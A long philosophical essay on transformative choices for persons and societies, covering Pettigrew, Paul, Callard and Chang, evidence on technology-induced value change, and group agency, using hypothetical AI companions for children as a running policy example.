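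### Comparing one self's figures with another's

Pettigrew gets the figure of 90 for the contented adoptive mother from a standard method based on gambles. The mother names the worst and best outcomes she can think of and marks them 0 and 100. Then she considers a gamble that gives her the best outcome with some probability and the worst outcome otherwise. If she finds a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome exactly as good as having adopted, then adopting is worth 90 to her.

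The end points are arbitrary. If she had marked them 0 and 50, her answers about the gambles would have been the same, but adopting would have come out at 45. Neither figure is more accurate than the other, just as 20° Celsius is no more accurate than 68° Fahrenheit. This does no harm while she uses one scale for everything, but now the figure has to be added to one from her present self:

Adopting: 40*w* + 45(1 − *w*) = 45 − 5*w*

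This can never exceed 45, while declining is still worth 60, so declining is better at every weight. Only the units in which she recorded her later life have changed, not the life itself or how she feels about it.

Giving every self the same end points, with its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, does not solve the problem, as Pettigrew's example of Michael shows. Michael keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new one becomes his 0, and every other outcome below his best moves up the scale. A lemon ice cream then counts as more valuable to him only because he has thought of something worse.

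The economist John Harsanyi suggested that one person could compare several people's situations by imagining being each of them. For example, Aneri might judge whether it would be better to be her friend Ben with one outcome or her friend Camille with another. But the woman deciding about adoption would have to imagine being the mother she might become, which Paul thinks people cannot do.

She might instead look for tastes that adoption won't change. Perhaps she will still prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla exactly as much as she does now. That would let her match the units of her present and later scales, but not their zero points. If the zero on her later scale should be 40 points higher, the 90 becomes 50, and declining is again the better choice at every weight.

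Pettigrew's own answer, the matching intervals solution, compares a change in how much someone values an outcome over time with the gap between two outcomes at a single time. Suppose the woman now values a serious illness at 10, adopting at 40 and a childless life at 60. After adopting, she might judge that she values having this child more than she used to, by about as much as the old gap of 50 between the illness and the childless life. Adopting has then gone from 40 to 90 on her old scale. If it has risen only by the gap between two holidays that she used to value at 50 and 55, it has gone from 40 to 45. A similar judgement about a second outcome would fix both the unit and the zero of her new scale. She only has to compare differences, not measure how strongly she wants anything in absolute terms.

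It is reasonable to ask this of someone who has changed careers, but much less reasonable to ask it of someone whose whole outlook has changed. To make the comparison, the mother has to remember how strongly she once cared about things, and her new values may affect those memories. To use the method before adopting, she also has to predict what she will say, or rely on what other adoptive parents say about themselves.

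We have some reason to doubt such reports. Pettigrew discusses people who suffer a major calamity, report lower well-being immediately afterwards, and soon report much the same level as before. They may have recovered, or they may have seen much worse things than they had imagined and so give the same number to a life they value less. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise cites research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as evidence that comparisons across a changed life are difficult. In 2022, Paul raised this difficulty as one of two objections to Pettigrew's book, and the matching intervals solution seems to me to meet it only in the easier cases.

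### Treating a later self as someone else

Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as third parties, weighing their interests as a policymaker would weigh those of different people. Someone deciding whether to become a parent wants to know whether to live that life themselves, not how to arrange things for a stranger.

Pettigrew had already accepted the comparison with a group in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short essay published by Open for Debate that describes a person as a collective of selves. The current self makes decisions for all of them until the next one takes over. It owes something to later selves because its decisions affect them, and it may owe something to earlier selves if it benefits from sacrifices they made. Pettigrew says the idea is not new, citing David Hume and some interpretations of the Buddhist doctrine that there is no unchanging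 self.

This explains why a later self's values might matter even when the present self dislikes them. But it replaces self-interest with something closer to a moral duty, and the Russian could ask why he has that duty to a man he regards as a traitor to his ideals. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar argument by Chan about Pascal's Wager, the case for trying to believe in God for the sake of infinite happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into a different person, the happiness would go to that person, and the unbeliever would have no self-interested reason to seek it.

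Pettigrew's account also leaves the weights largely open, since, as Burri points out, rationality requires only that they add up to 1. Pettigrew does suggest that it is more reasonable to give more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories and values. This protects people from dropping their commitments whenever other values would be easier to satisfy. It would also support Fernando's gift to charity, but Burri objects that by the same reasoning Fernanda should buy the portraits. One could add that morally better values deserve more weight. The method allows this, but the extra weight would then come from a moral judgement made outside the calculation.

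The woman in the adoption example can therefore use the method to find out what her choice depends on, but it doesn't settle the choice. If she trusts the figure of 90 and is certain how her values will change, the choice depends only on whether her present self should have more than 60% of the say. Two friends who disagree about what she should do can also use the method to find out whether they disagree about that share, how likely she is to change, or how much she will come to love the child.

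## Choosing for discovery, by aspiration or by commitment

Pettigrew's method requires a number for how much the later self will value the new life, and a person facing a transformative experience may have no good way to estimate it. L. A. Paul, Agnes Callard and Ruth Chang have each described a way to choose reasonably without predicting what that life will be like.

### Choosing to find out

Paul proposes choosing for "revelation", which means deciding based on whether one wants to discover what a new experience is like. People can't know in advance what parenthood is like, but they can know whether they want to find out. They can rationally have a child if they want that discovery more than they want to keep their present life, and rationally stay childless if they would rather not find out. They don't need to know their future preferences beforehand either, because those are part of what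 they discover.

In *Choosing to be changed*, McQueen (2017) gives the example of Julia, a doctor who has always lived and worked in a small English town and is wondering whether to volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't imagine what the work would be like or how it would change her, but she knows whether she likes having new experiences and seeing what they do to her. On Paul's account, knowing this is enough for her to decide rationally.

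On this account, it can also be reasonable to refuse. Paul remarks that people seem content after a frontal lobotomy, but this is no reason to have one. Similarly, someone may accept the evidence that they would be happier as a parent and still prefer to remain who they are. Paul does not think such people are failing to see what is good for them.

Chang finds the proposal odd. In *Transformative Choices* (2015), Chang argues that deciding to have a child is mainly deciding whether to bring someone into the world, and that treating it as a decision about gaining knowledge misdescribes it. A person can answer the related question of whether they want to find out what parenthood is like, but that answer does not settle whether to have a child.

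Another objection to choosing for discovery is moral. If someone asks their spouse "Why did you marry me?", "To find out what it would be like" is a poor answer. McQueen cites Shupe's related point that when parents choose a cochlear implant for their deaf child, how much they value discovery hardly matters, because the child will live with the result. McQueen extends this to decisions about one's own life, since a new career or a move abroad also affects a partner and a family.

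Paul agrees that moral reasons count, and says that what a life would be like matters when those reasons do not settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same complaint also applies to anyone who has a child purely out of self-interest. Both replies seem fair, but they make discovery only one reason among several. McQueen accepts it as one reason, for example as a tie-breaker for someone torn between family life and travel, but thinks people should base most big decisions on their existing values and commitments. If Julia cares about helping people in need, she has good reason to go to Syria, however it turns out for her. This approach relies on a person's present values, so it is less attractive when those values are poor, as with Fernanda and her portraits.

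Callard objects that discovery cannot rank two transformative options. A school leaver choosing between the army and medical school will become someone new either way, so a wish to discover who they will become favours neither. Paul says that such a person must choose to discover one kind of life over another, but this doesn't explain what would make one discovery worth more. The school leaver might say that a doctor's life sounds more worthwhile, which is a sensible reason, but it relies on a vague idea of what is good about being a doctor, not just on curiosity.

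### Working towards a value

Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, builds her account on such vague ideas. Her 2018 book *Aspiration: The Agency of Becoming* is about people who try to acquire a value they do not yet have, and her main example is learning to appreciate classical music. A review of the book describes Gina, a college student considering a music appreciation class. Gina doesn't care much for classical music, but she has glimpsed something in it and is dissatisfied with her indifference. She can't say exactly what she hopes to gain, because if she knew, she would already value the music.

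Callard calls Gina's reason for taking the class "proleptic", meaning that it is provisional and anticipates a better one. For now, Gina might say only that people she admires find the music moving. If the class goes well, she will later listen for the sake of the music itself, and will see that this was what she had been looking for. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard stresses that the person knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. Thomason explains in a review titled *Aspiration* that Callard thinks people can act rationally on an idea of the good that they know to be slightly wrong.

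Gina's decision to sign up comes partway through a process of learning that began with the glimpses. Afterwards she still has to do the work, which, as The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* notes, includes keeping herself awake in class. Ullmann-Margalit, by contrast, thought that a person making a big decision could only take a leap of faith, since the old self's reasons do not extend to the new life. Callard thinks that even the decision to have a child usually belongs to a longer process, because many prospective parents have spent years thinking and learning about it.

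Suppose a pill could make Gina love Mahler overnight. She might end up with the same taste as she would from the class and be just as glad of it, but she would have had no chance to test her reasons along the way. In the class, she may find by the sixth week that the music offers something different from what she expected, or nothing, and then she can leave.

Callard's account also partly answers the question of whose values should decide. Gina already thinks her present taste is missing something, so she does not have to give it equal weight with her later taste. Parfit's Russian, by contrast, expects his later values to be worse. But the account does not show that what a person aspires to is worth having. A cult recruit may also have glimpsed something he takes to be valuable, and may have learned to see his doubts as a defect he needs to overcome.

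### Committing when other reasons run out

Chang thinks philosophers have worried too much about changes that come after a choice. Like other defenders of present values, Chang points out that what people expect to want later can inform what they prefer now. The woman in the adoption example expects to value adopting at 90 afterwards, so she might raise her present figure for it from 40 to 70. Adopting would then rank above declining, which she values at 60, and she should adopt. If she suspects that the 90 would come from deluding herself, and she hates that idea, she might lower her present figure instead.

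Chang mentions that the woman could also go by a "master" set of preferences, those she would have if she knew every relevant fact about her life, or put off the decision and divide it into smaller ones. Chang concludes that merely undergoing a later change poses no special problem for theories of rational choice, unless someone shows that none of these approaches works.

This shows that such theories can produce a recommendation, but they may produce conflicting ones. The woman's present preferences could favour declining while her master preferences favour adopting. Chang does not say which should take priority, so the question of whose values to use remains open.

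Chang is more interested in cases where the choice itself changes the person. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a luxurious life to volunteer in a war zone may become a different sort of person by deciding to go, before leaving. Chang explains this by arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose neither having a child nor staying childless seems better for someone's well-being. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a part-time nanny, would make it the better option. Often it would not, so the two are not equally good.

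When options are on a par, the reasons that the world supplies don't settle the choice. Chang thinks a person can then create a new reason by committing to something about one option, such as the bond between parent and child. The commitment can give this person most reason to have a child. People who do not commit may drift into parenthood because all their friends are having children, or pick an option arbitrarily. Their lives may change just as much, but in Chang's terms the change happens to them and is not something they do.

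Chang holds that the reasons supplied by the world take priority over reasons created by commitment. If having a child would make someone suicidal, no commitment can make it the right choice. This is her reply to the objection that her view lets people justify anything by choosing it, so that a gangster could give himself a reason to shoot his enemies in the kneecaps simply by deciding to. Many philosophers still reject the view because they deny that willing something can ever create a reason for it. Chang's view also covers much smaller changes than Paul's does. On her account, someone who commits to chocolate mousse over a fruit cup has changed who they are very slightly.

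### A technology nobody has lived with

In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) asks how people can think about radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far above anything now possible. One of his main examples is technology that greatly slows ageing. He thinks people can choose only by their present values, but those values usually include some openness to change. That openness lets people become doctors or parents. They have watched others do it, so they have some idea, perhaps a naive one, of which values they will have to give up.

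Blackford thinks choosing radical enhancement is closer to adventure than to aspiration, because there are no role models, mentors or self-help books for it. He takes this contrast from Callard, who did not apply it to enhancement. Her example of an adventurer is a young American who sets off for Europe to "find herself" with no particular aim. Blackford calls radical enhancement "doubly unknown" because it would transform people, and in a way that nobody has yet observed. He thinks this is a reason to hesitate, but a weaker one in a society where many people are already enhanced.

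Paul's account suits the adventurer best. The first person to try a brain implant that greatly improves memory can do it to find out what happens. But the less anyone knows about the implant, the more there is to discover, so the account may most strongly recommend trying it when caution seems most appropriate. Paul mentions a similar case, the creation of an AI that could surpass anything people can do. There would be a great deal to discover, but few people would accept curiosity as a sufficient reason to build one.

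Aspiration is harder without role models, though perhaps not impossible. The first people to enjoy each new kind of music had no experts to copy, but they knew older music, and they could listen to the new music again and notice more. Similarly, someone who loves learning languages might aspire to speak 20 of them with the help of an implant, because they already know part of what is good about that. They could not aspire in this way to whatever a mind with an IQ of 500 would care about, because they have not glimpsed any of it.

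Chang's account has a different difficulty, because people can commit only once their other reasons have run out. With a familiar choice, they can find out enough to judge that the options are on a par. But Chang accepts that people may be unable to assess the value of an experience that uses an ability no human has ever had, such as teleporting oneself by thought. If a technology offered such an ability, nobody could tell whether using it and refusing it were on a par, or whether one was far better for undiscovered reasons. If the technology would make its users miserable, their commitment to it would not give them most reason to use it.

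### What a society would need in order to aspire

Blackford thinks that societies also face transformative choices, and that they are less likely than individuals to have role models. Some can watch societies that are further ahead, but the first to change has no example to follow. He adds that liberal democracies have often been open to changes in their values, and that this has served them well. If earlier generations had foreseen the decline of many sexual taboos, or of many old reasons for going to war, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial. But we judge those changes with values that they helped to produce. The argument is stronger for benefits that earlier generations would also have recognised, such as fewer deaths in war.

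Suppose for now that a society can aspire in something like the way Gina does. A country considering AI companions would then need an aim that its people already partly understand. They may have noticed, for example, that many shy children never tell anyone what is troubling them, and want those children to have someone to confide in. Predicting that everyone will come to like AI companions would not be enough, because it gives today's parents nothing to work towards.

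The country would also need someone to learn from. If a neighbouring country had introduced companions ten years earlier, legislators could talk to 13-year-olds who had grown up with them, and to teachers who had taught children both before and after. The teachers would be important because the teenagers could describe their own childhood but could not compare it with one without companions. Callard's *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* treats a liberal arts education as the model case of aspiration. Liberal arts students also learn from people who already value the subject.

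Finally, the country would have to be able to reverse its decision, as Gina can by leaving the class. Blackford recommends gradual steps for a similar reason. If shy children turned out to confide only in their companions, people would have to notice this while they still cared whether the children confided in anyone else.

The first country to introduce AI companions could not first see how they had affected another country. It could still aspire to help shy children, but for everything else that companions might change, it would be on an adventure. Callard's young American decides for herself to go to Europe, but the first children to have AI companions would be about three years old, too young to make that choice themselves.

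## How technologies change what societies value

The worry about AI companions assumes that growing up with them will give children different values. That assumption could be wrong. Values also change with income, schooling, war and religion, and sometimes a technology spreads because people's values have already changed.

*Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) describes two theories that leave technology little room to change values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that ten basic values are universal, so only their relative importance can change. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart holds that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another. Other researchers have found that migration, education and terrorist attacks can change adults' values too. But if Inglehart is roughly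 right, today's parents will keep judging AI companions much as they do now, and any change will appear in their children's judgments.

### Six mechanisms

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways technology can change what people believe and do about right and wrong. It sorts them into three groups, by whether the technology affects decisions, relationships or perception.

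Technology affects decisions by adding or removing options, or by changing an option's drawbacks, such as its price, its risk or the shame attached to it. Before mobile phones, nobody could reach people who were out of the house, so they needed no excuse for not answering. Now they may have to explain themselves. Without contraception, the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy is over 85% by some estimates, and effective contraception brings it below 5%. Technology can also make an option riskier. A girl from a strict religious community could once break its rules among friends, but now any of them might film her.

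In relationships, technology can supply new partners (including artificial ones), change what partners expect of each other, or shift the balance of power. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salespeople became more honest once customers could compare prices online and end an unpleasant negotiation by hanging up. Changes in expectations are harder to trace. Some historians think washing machines and other appliances freed women for paid work and so created an expectation that they would do it. Others think people began to expect cleaner clothes, and women kept washing them. Danaher and Sætra do not take sides, but the continuing disagreement suggests that the effects of AI companions will not be settled quickly either.

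The last mechanism is a change in how people see things. Ultrasound showed expectant parents the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that this changed what the foetus was to them, though not in the same way for everyone. The image probably strengthened the convictions of people who already thought of the foetus as a child, while others came to see a patient whom doctors could treat, or whose birth they could prevent. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that technologies often have their moral effects through new concepts, such as brain death.

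One change in values can also lead to another. Reliable contraception made sex outside marriage more acceptable. Some of the people who then had sex outside marriage used no contraception, or it failed, so more unmarried women had children. According to the economist Marina Adshade, that reduced the stigma of having a child outside marriage, an effect few people would have predicted from better contraception.

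### The pill in the Netherlands

Listing the mechanisms by which technology could change values does not show how much it has changed them. The contraceptive pill is the standard example of such a change, and van de Poel examines the case of one country.

When the pill reached the Netherlands around 1963, the public norm was still that sex belonged in marriage, but many people's private values had already begun to shift. The pill made it easier for them to act on those values, and as more of them did, the norm weakened. Condoms had been available for centuries without having this effect, so the lower risk of pregnancy cannot be the whole explanation. A woman could take the pill at a different time from having sex, or for medical reasons, which made it less embarrassing to ask for. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it, and it seems unlikely that all of them wanted a freer sexual morality.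 The pill sped up a change already under way, and it is hard to say how far that change would have gone without it.

Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe earlier contraceptives, which often failed, because they did not want to add to the number of abortions. The pill hardly ever failed, so they expected it to reduce that number, but the abortion rate barely changed. One explanation is that the pill led people to think of pregnancy as something to plan, which made them less willing to accept an accidental one. The two effects could cancel out. In a hypothetical case where 20% of 1,000 accidental pregnancies end in abortion, there are 200 abortions. If the pill cuts accidental pregnancies to 400 but half of them now end in abortion, there are still 200.

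If this explanation is right, the pill is a clear case of a technology changing the standard people had used to judge it. The doctors approved of the pill because it would prevent unwanted pregnancies, and it then changed which pregnancies people did not want.

### Values as tools

In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) draw on the philosopher John Dewey to offer a more general explanation. They treat values as tools for evaluating situations. People bring these tools from earlier experience, share them to some extent, and revise them when they stop working.

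On this account, values begin to change when a technology puts people in a situation that feels wrong, although they cannot yet say what the problem is. They first try to resolve it with the values they already have. If those don't help, they reinterpret them, act on the new interpretation and see whether the unease goes away. Sometimes the new interpretation applies only to the case at hand. If it spreads to other cases, the shared value itself has changed. Occasionally no existing value helps, and people develop a new one.

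Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, came out in 2013. Google promised users control over their own data, which is how people commonly understood privacy at the time. That control did not protect bystanders, such as people at the next table or in a gym locker room, who could not tell whether the wearer was filming. Some people called Glass the end of privacy. Others began to describe privacy in ways that covered bystanders, such as the ordinary courtesy of not paying close attention to strangers.

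The internet's capacity to store everything had a similar effect. People lost jobs over old photographs, and in 2014 a European court recognised a right to have some search results removed. Van de Poel and Kudina classify this as a change in a shared value, but concede that the idea was not entirely new. A British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some old convictions behind. Their example of a new value is sustainability, which became a global concern after a United Nations commission reported on it in 1987, although German foresters were using the term in 1713. Whether a value is new or revised seems to depend a good deal on how broadly one describes it.

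In these examples, people's values changed and they came to disapprove of the technology, or at least part of it. Danaher and Sætra mention long-haul holidays, which seemed harmless until people understood what flying does to the climate. So a government that adopts a technology cannot assume later generations will approve of it just because they grew up with it.

However, the account works best when people notice that something is wrong. Van de Poel and Kudina accept that a new situation changes values only if it makes people uneasy enough to start asking questions. An adult at dinner with someone wearing Google Glass could feel uneasy because they remembered dinners without cameras, but a child who has confided in an AI companion since the age of three has no earlier experience to compare it with.

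### Who changes, and in what direction

In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2025) distinguishes three patterns of change, one of which applies to that child. In simple change, most people in a society give up one set of values and adopt another. In the usual account of the contraceptive pill, for example, sexual freedom replaced chastity and fidelity.

In emergent change, people acquire values in a new setting without giving up any they already held. Nickel's example is Jones, a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who makes friends around the world online. He and others like him come to care about open access and playful fellowship. These values don't replace any others, because he had no earlier views about how people should behave online. Conflict comes later, when the new setting overlaps with the rest of life. For instance, many employees accept monitoring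 software in the office but object to it when they work from home.

In differential change, the values of groups within a society change in different ways. Nickel argues that the usual story of the pill leaves out many American evangelicals and African Americans. Black Americans had not controlled their own reproduction under slavery, and had regained that control only recently and insecurely. For them the pill arrived alongside forced sterilisation, and both helped to stigmatise Black women for having children. Any change in values that followed had a different starting point and a different outcome from the change among white liberals.

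AI companions could change values in two less familiar ways. Children who grew up with them would form their expectations of friendship without giving up earlier ones, and families who refused them might come to value human company more than they do now. A national survey that reported only the average could miss this split.

People may also fail to notice that their values have changed. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s and absorbed many of the racist and homophobic attitudes around him. He no longer holds them, but he cannot remember any moment when he gave them up. Pleasants concludes that such changes result mainly from social structure, not from individual experience. Nickel replies that individual experience still matters, because confusion about which values apply can explain why some societies reach a stalemate instead of a new consensus. Nickel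 adds that researchers still need to test the three patterns against historical cases.

### Television and the plough

Historical examples leave it unclear whether a technology or something else caused a change in values. Economists have tried to find out by comparing places that received a technology at different times. If attitudes shift in villages soon after cable television arrives, but not in similar villages that do not have it yet, cable is a plausible cause.

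Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, used this method in rural India, with survey data from 180 villages for 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during that time. After it arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons. They also reported more say in their own lives and had fewer children. The study is unusually relevant because it measures attitudes as well as behaviour. But women who watched urban television may have learned which answers educated people give and repeated them to interviewers without changing their minds. The fall in births suggests that more than their answers changed, although it does not show that they came to think beatings are wrong. Three years is also too short to show whether the new attitudes last.

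In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) studied the spread of Rede Globo, the network that made nearly all of Brazil's popular evening serials. In the 115 serials they examined from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one, while real Brazilian women had far more. Globo's signal reached 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970 and 3,147 by 1991. The researchers could therefore compare areas before and after the signal arrived, adjusting for wealth, education and access to doctors.

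Women in areas with Globo's signal were about 6% less likely to give birth in a given year than they would have been without it, roughly the effect of two more years of schooling. The effect was larger, at 11%, for women aged 35 to 44, and there was no clear effect below 25. This suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later. Births did not begin to fall before Globo arrived, which they would have done if the network had simply chosen areas where families were already shrinking.

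The effect is still small next to the overall decline. Between 1970 and 1991, the average number of children that women aged 15 to 49 had borne fell from 2.98 to 2.36. The arrival of Globo lowered it by about 0.03:

0.03 ÷ (2.98 − 2.36) ≈ 0.05

The signal accounts for about a twentieth of the fall. Many households had no television set, so the effect on women who watched was larger. La Ferrara and colleagues estimate it at around 0.07, which is still a modest share of the fall.

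This study measures only behaviour, because the census contained no questions about attitudes. A couple who stop at two children may have come to value large families less, or they may value them as much as ever but want a refrigerator more. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name children after characters in the serials, so they were clearly paying attention, but the names are weak evidence of how many children they thought a good family should have.

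The content of the programmes seems to have mattered more than having a television. A second network, which broadcast mainly Mexican and American imports, had no significant effect on births. Several of Globo's writers opposed the military government and used their plots to spread ideas about freedom and women's emancipation. The effect of AI companions would likewise depend heavily on what their manufacturers designed them to say.

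The plough shows how long such effects might last. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that plough farming shaped gender roles. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so men did most of the field work where farmers used ploughs, while women did more of it where farmers used hoes. Alesina and colleagues found that people whose ancestors farmed with the plough hold less equal views about men and women today. They are more likely to agree, for example, that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, and fewer of the women work outside the home.

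Societies that already favoured men may have been quicker to take up the plough. To address this possibility, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that some crops, such as wheat, benefit much more from ploughing than others, such as millet, and that soil and climate largely determine which of them people can grow. They also compared children of immigrants who live in the same country but have different ancestry. The pattern held in both tests, though some doubt remains because many centuries separate the cause from the effect. Most of the people in these surveys have never ploughed a field, so if the explanation is correct, a society could abandon a technology and keep the values it had helped to produce.

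None of the three studies asked people what they thought of television or ploughs. The studies support the claim that technology can change values, but the problem with AI companions arises only if people also use their changed values to judge the companions. An Indian woman who no longer accepts wife-beating may be grateful to cable television, or may never have connected the two. The Dutch abortion figures are more relevant, but they have other possible explanations. A technology that children talk to every day would quite likely affect how they later judge it, though the best causal studies do not show this directly.

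### Forecasting values

If legislators could predict how values would change, they could at least take the change into account. Danaher has proposed "axiological futurism", a systematic study of how values might develop (axiology is the theory of what is good). It maps possible systems of values according to what counts as good, who matters morally, what takes priority and how goods should be distributed. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, supports the project but worries about the size of the map, which includes a society where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees.

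Danaher would narrow the possibilities with evidence from history and psychology, and with the list of goods philosophers already recognise, such as friendship, knowledge and health. Hopster thinks the list is too restrictive, because a similar list made a century ago would probably have left out sustainability. Values can also drop off the list. Until the early twentieth century, people in England treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter, and now hardly anyone does.

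Hopster proposes considering only "realistic possibilities", which must pass two tests. A change must be consistent with what we know, and there must be some positive reason to expect it, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching society fails the second test, but the possibility that children with AI companions will come to see human friends as unreliable passes both. Technology has changed what people expect of each other before. Mobile phones, for example, made people feel entitled to a quick reply.

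However, knowing that a value change is realistically possible does not tell us how probable it is. Van de Poel argues that there are no general laws of value change, only mechanisms that may or may not operate in a new case. Nobody could therefore defend a figure like the invented example's 60% chance that children would come to prefer their companion to any human confidant. An expected value calculation would lack reliable probabilities as well as an agreed set of values.

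Hopster proposes looking for harmful futures instead of trying to rank futures by likelihood. He takes this approach from climate research, where some scientists want more attention paid to unlikely but realistic disasters, such as an overturning of the Gulf Stream this century. Engineers would identify the changes in values that would do the most damage, check whether they are realistic, and make designs that people can adapt if one occurs.

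This is sensible advice for a flood, which almost everyone would regard as harmful both before and after it happened. But Blackford's point about sexual taboos applies to changes in values, because people who foresee such a change may prevent one that later generations would welcome. A Dutch committee considering the pill in 1960 might well have ranked widespread acceptance of sex before marriage as the greatest danger.

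## Whether the problem carries over from persons to societies

Most Dutch people today would probably think such a committee had worried about the wrong thing, but they would be judging it by values that the pill helped to spread. Blackford calls this the social version of a transformative choice. A country adopts a policy whose results its citizens would have rejected if they had known about them, and the citizens later welcome those results because the policy changed their standards.

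The problem depends on the policy causing the change in standards. If Dutch sexual morality would have changed just as much without the pill, people's approval of the pill now would not be odd. The pill seems to have sped up a change already under way, so it fits Blackford's description only in part. AI companions would fit it better if growing up with them led children to see human friends as unreliable.

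Sebo and Paul also think that groups make transformative choices. Their examples range from flatmates choosing a new roommate to a society deciding whether to open its borders. They warn that the right approach may differ for a person, a small group and a large one.

### No single experience

Being a parent feels like something, but it is doubtful that being a state such as Norway does. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, argues that organised groups have little or no conscious experience. The argument relies on integrated information theory, a disputed theory that ties a system's consciousness to how strongly its parts depend on one another. Researchers measure this by finding the division that leaves the system's two halves most independent. If even those halves depend heavily on each other, as they do in the human cortex, the system scores high. List expects a state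 to score far below a mouse because a state is easy to divide, with ministries that work largely on their own and most of the thinking going on inside individual heads.

Other philosophers disagree. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer replies to List that groups could in principle be conscious, though not in the way individuals are.

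The decision about AI companions does not depend on who is right. Legislators who ask what childhood with these companions would be like are asking about the children's experiences, which will differ from child to child.

But the legislators will remain ignorant in a way that parents do not. Someone who has a child finds out what parenthood is like, but a legislator who votes for AI companions at 50 will never find out what it is like to grow up with one. It is as if Mary sent other people out of the black-and-white room and stayed behind. She could ask them about red when they came back, but she would have to rely on their answers.

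### Whether a state can hold values and lose them

A society can go through something like a personally transformative experience only if it has values to change. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea that groups can have aims and beliefs of their own in the book *Group Agency* (2011). They count something as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- It has beliefs, meaning states that represent how things are.
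- It has desires, meaning states that represent how things are to be.
- It can act on its desires in the light of its beliefs.

None of these conditions mentions consciousness. The shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket are not an agent, because nothing about them as a group functions as a belief or a desire. A court, a company or a state can be an agent if its members organise it suitably. List thinks we should accept such agents, at least provisionally, because some of the best theories in social science explain the behaviour of firms and other organisations by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

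A sceptic could say that this is just a convenient way of talking about a lot of people. But a group's position can differ from what most of its members think, as List and Pettit show with a puzzle about voting. Suppose three parties of equal size are deciding whether the state should pay for AI companions:

| | Companions reduce loneliness | If they do, the state should pay for them | The state should pay for them |
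|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party B | Yes | No | No |
| Party C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each party is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A parliament that wants to be consistent therefore cannot simply follow the majority on every question. It could vote on the two reasons and treat the conclusion as settled. The state would then pay for companions even though two of the three parties are against it. (Pettigrew's Maura and Noni had a similar problem when they agreed to see a film for conflicting reasons.)

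Sebo and Paul describe two ways a group can come to have values. Its members can endorse a value directly, for example by writing it into a law. They can also establish it indirectly, by acting together in ways that make sense only if the group has that value. Suppose a school law says that every pupil should have an adult to confide in, and the government pays for counsellors. After AI companions arrive, the education ministry stops replacing counsellors who retire, and 20 years later parliament deletes the clause because it no longer matches what schools do. The state has lost a value, though many of its citizens may still hold it. The state could also keep the value long after most citizens had stopped caring about it, if the clause stayed in force.

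It is less clear that the loss would matter in itself. Parfit's Russian thought of losing his ideals as a kind of death, but List holds that only individual people, and perhaps individual animals, matter ultimately, and that groups matter only through them. On this view, deleting the clause is bad only if it harms pupils or goes against something citizens care about.

### A population that disagrees and is replaced

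Talking about a society's present values suggests that it has a single set of them. Blackford thinks that some conflicts of values in modern pluralistic societies are fundamental and permanent. In the first calculation about AI companions, today's parents gave them an expected value of −22, and the generation that grew up with them gave them 32. Suppose instead that 60% of today's adults judge companions as those parents did and 40% already judge them as the later generation would. A majority would vote to keep companions out, which scores 0. But if both groups' figures are on the same scale, the average is:

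0.6 × (−22) + 0.4 × 32 = −0.4

This is almost the same as keeping companions out. The country therefore needs a way to deal with conflicting values even if companions will not change anyone's. It could count votes, average the figures or give minorities rights that the majority cannot override, and these methods can lead to different decisions.

The population also changes as people die and others grow up. Say that 40 out of every 100 adults die over the next 30 years, and that supporters and opponents of companions die at the same rate. That leaves 24 supporters and 36 opponents. Another 40 people reach adulthood, having grown up with companions, and 36 of them approve:

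In favour: 24 + 36 = 60

Against: 36 + 4 = 40

The majority view has reversed, although no adult has changed their mind. Unlike a new parent, whose own priorities have shifted, most of the new supporters of companions never held the older values.

Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's later selves as third parties. This objection is weaker for societies, because many future citizens are different people from the present ones. Weighing one group's values against another's is a normal part of a legislator's job, although it is still hard to say how much weight each generation should get.

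### Self-government in place of authenticity

Paul objected to Sally's choosing by statistics alone, and a similar problem can arise in politics. Suppose a ministry predicts that AI companions will make the country slightly happier, and introduces them although most citizens oppose them. The citizens could accept the prediction and still object that nobody asked them what kind of country they wanted.

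A society's closest equivalent to authenticity is probably collective self-government, in which citizens argue about a decision in public and then make it themselves or through people they can vote out. This requires less imagination than Paul asks of Sally. Citizens do not have to imagine a childhood with a companion, or agree about what it would be like, as long as each has a fair chance to influence the result. They can also rely on experts for facts and still make the decision themselves.

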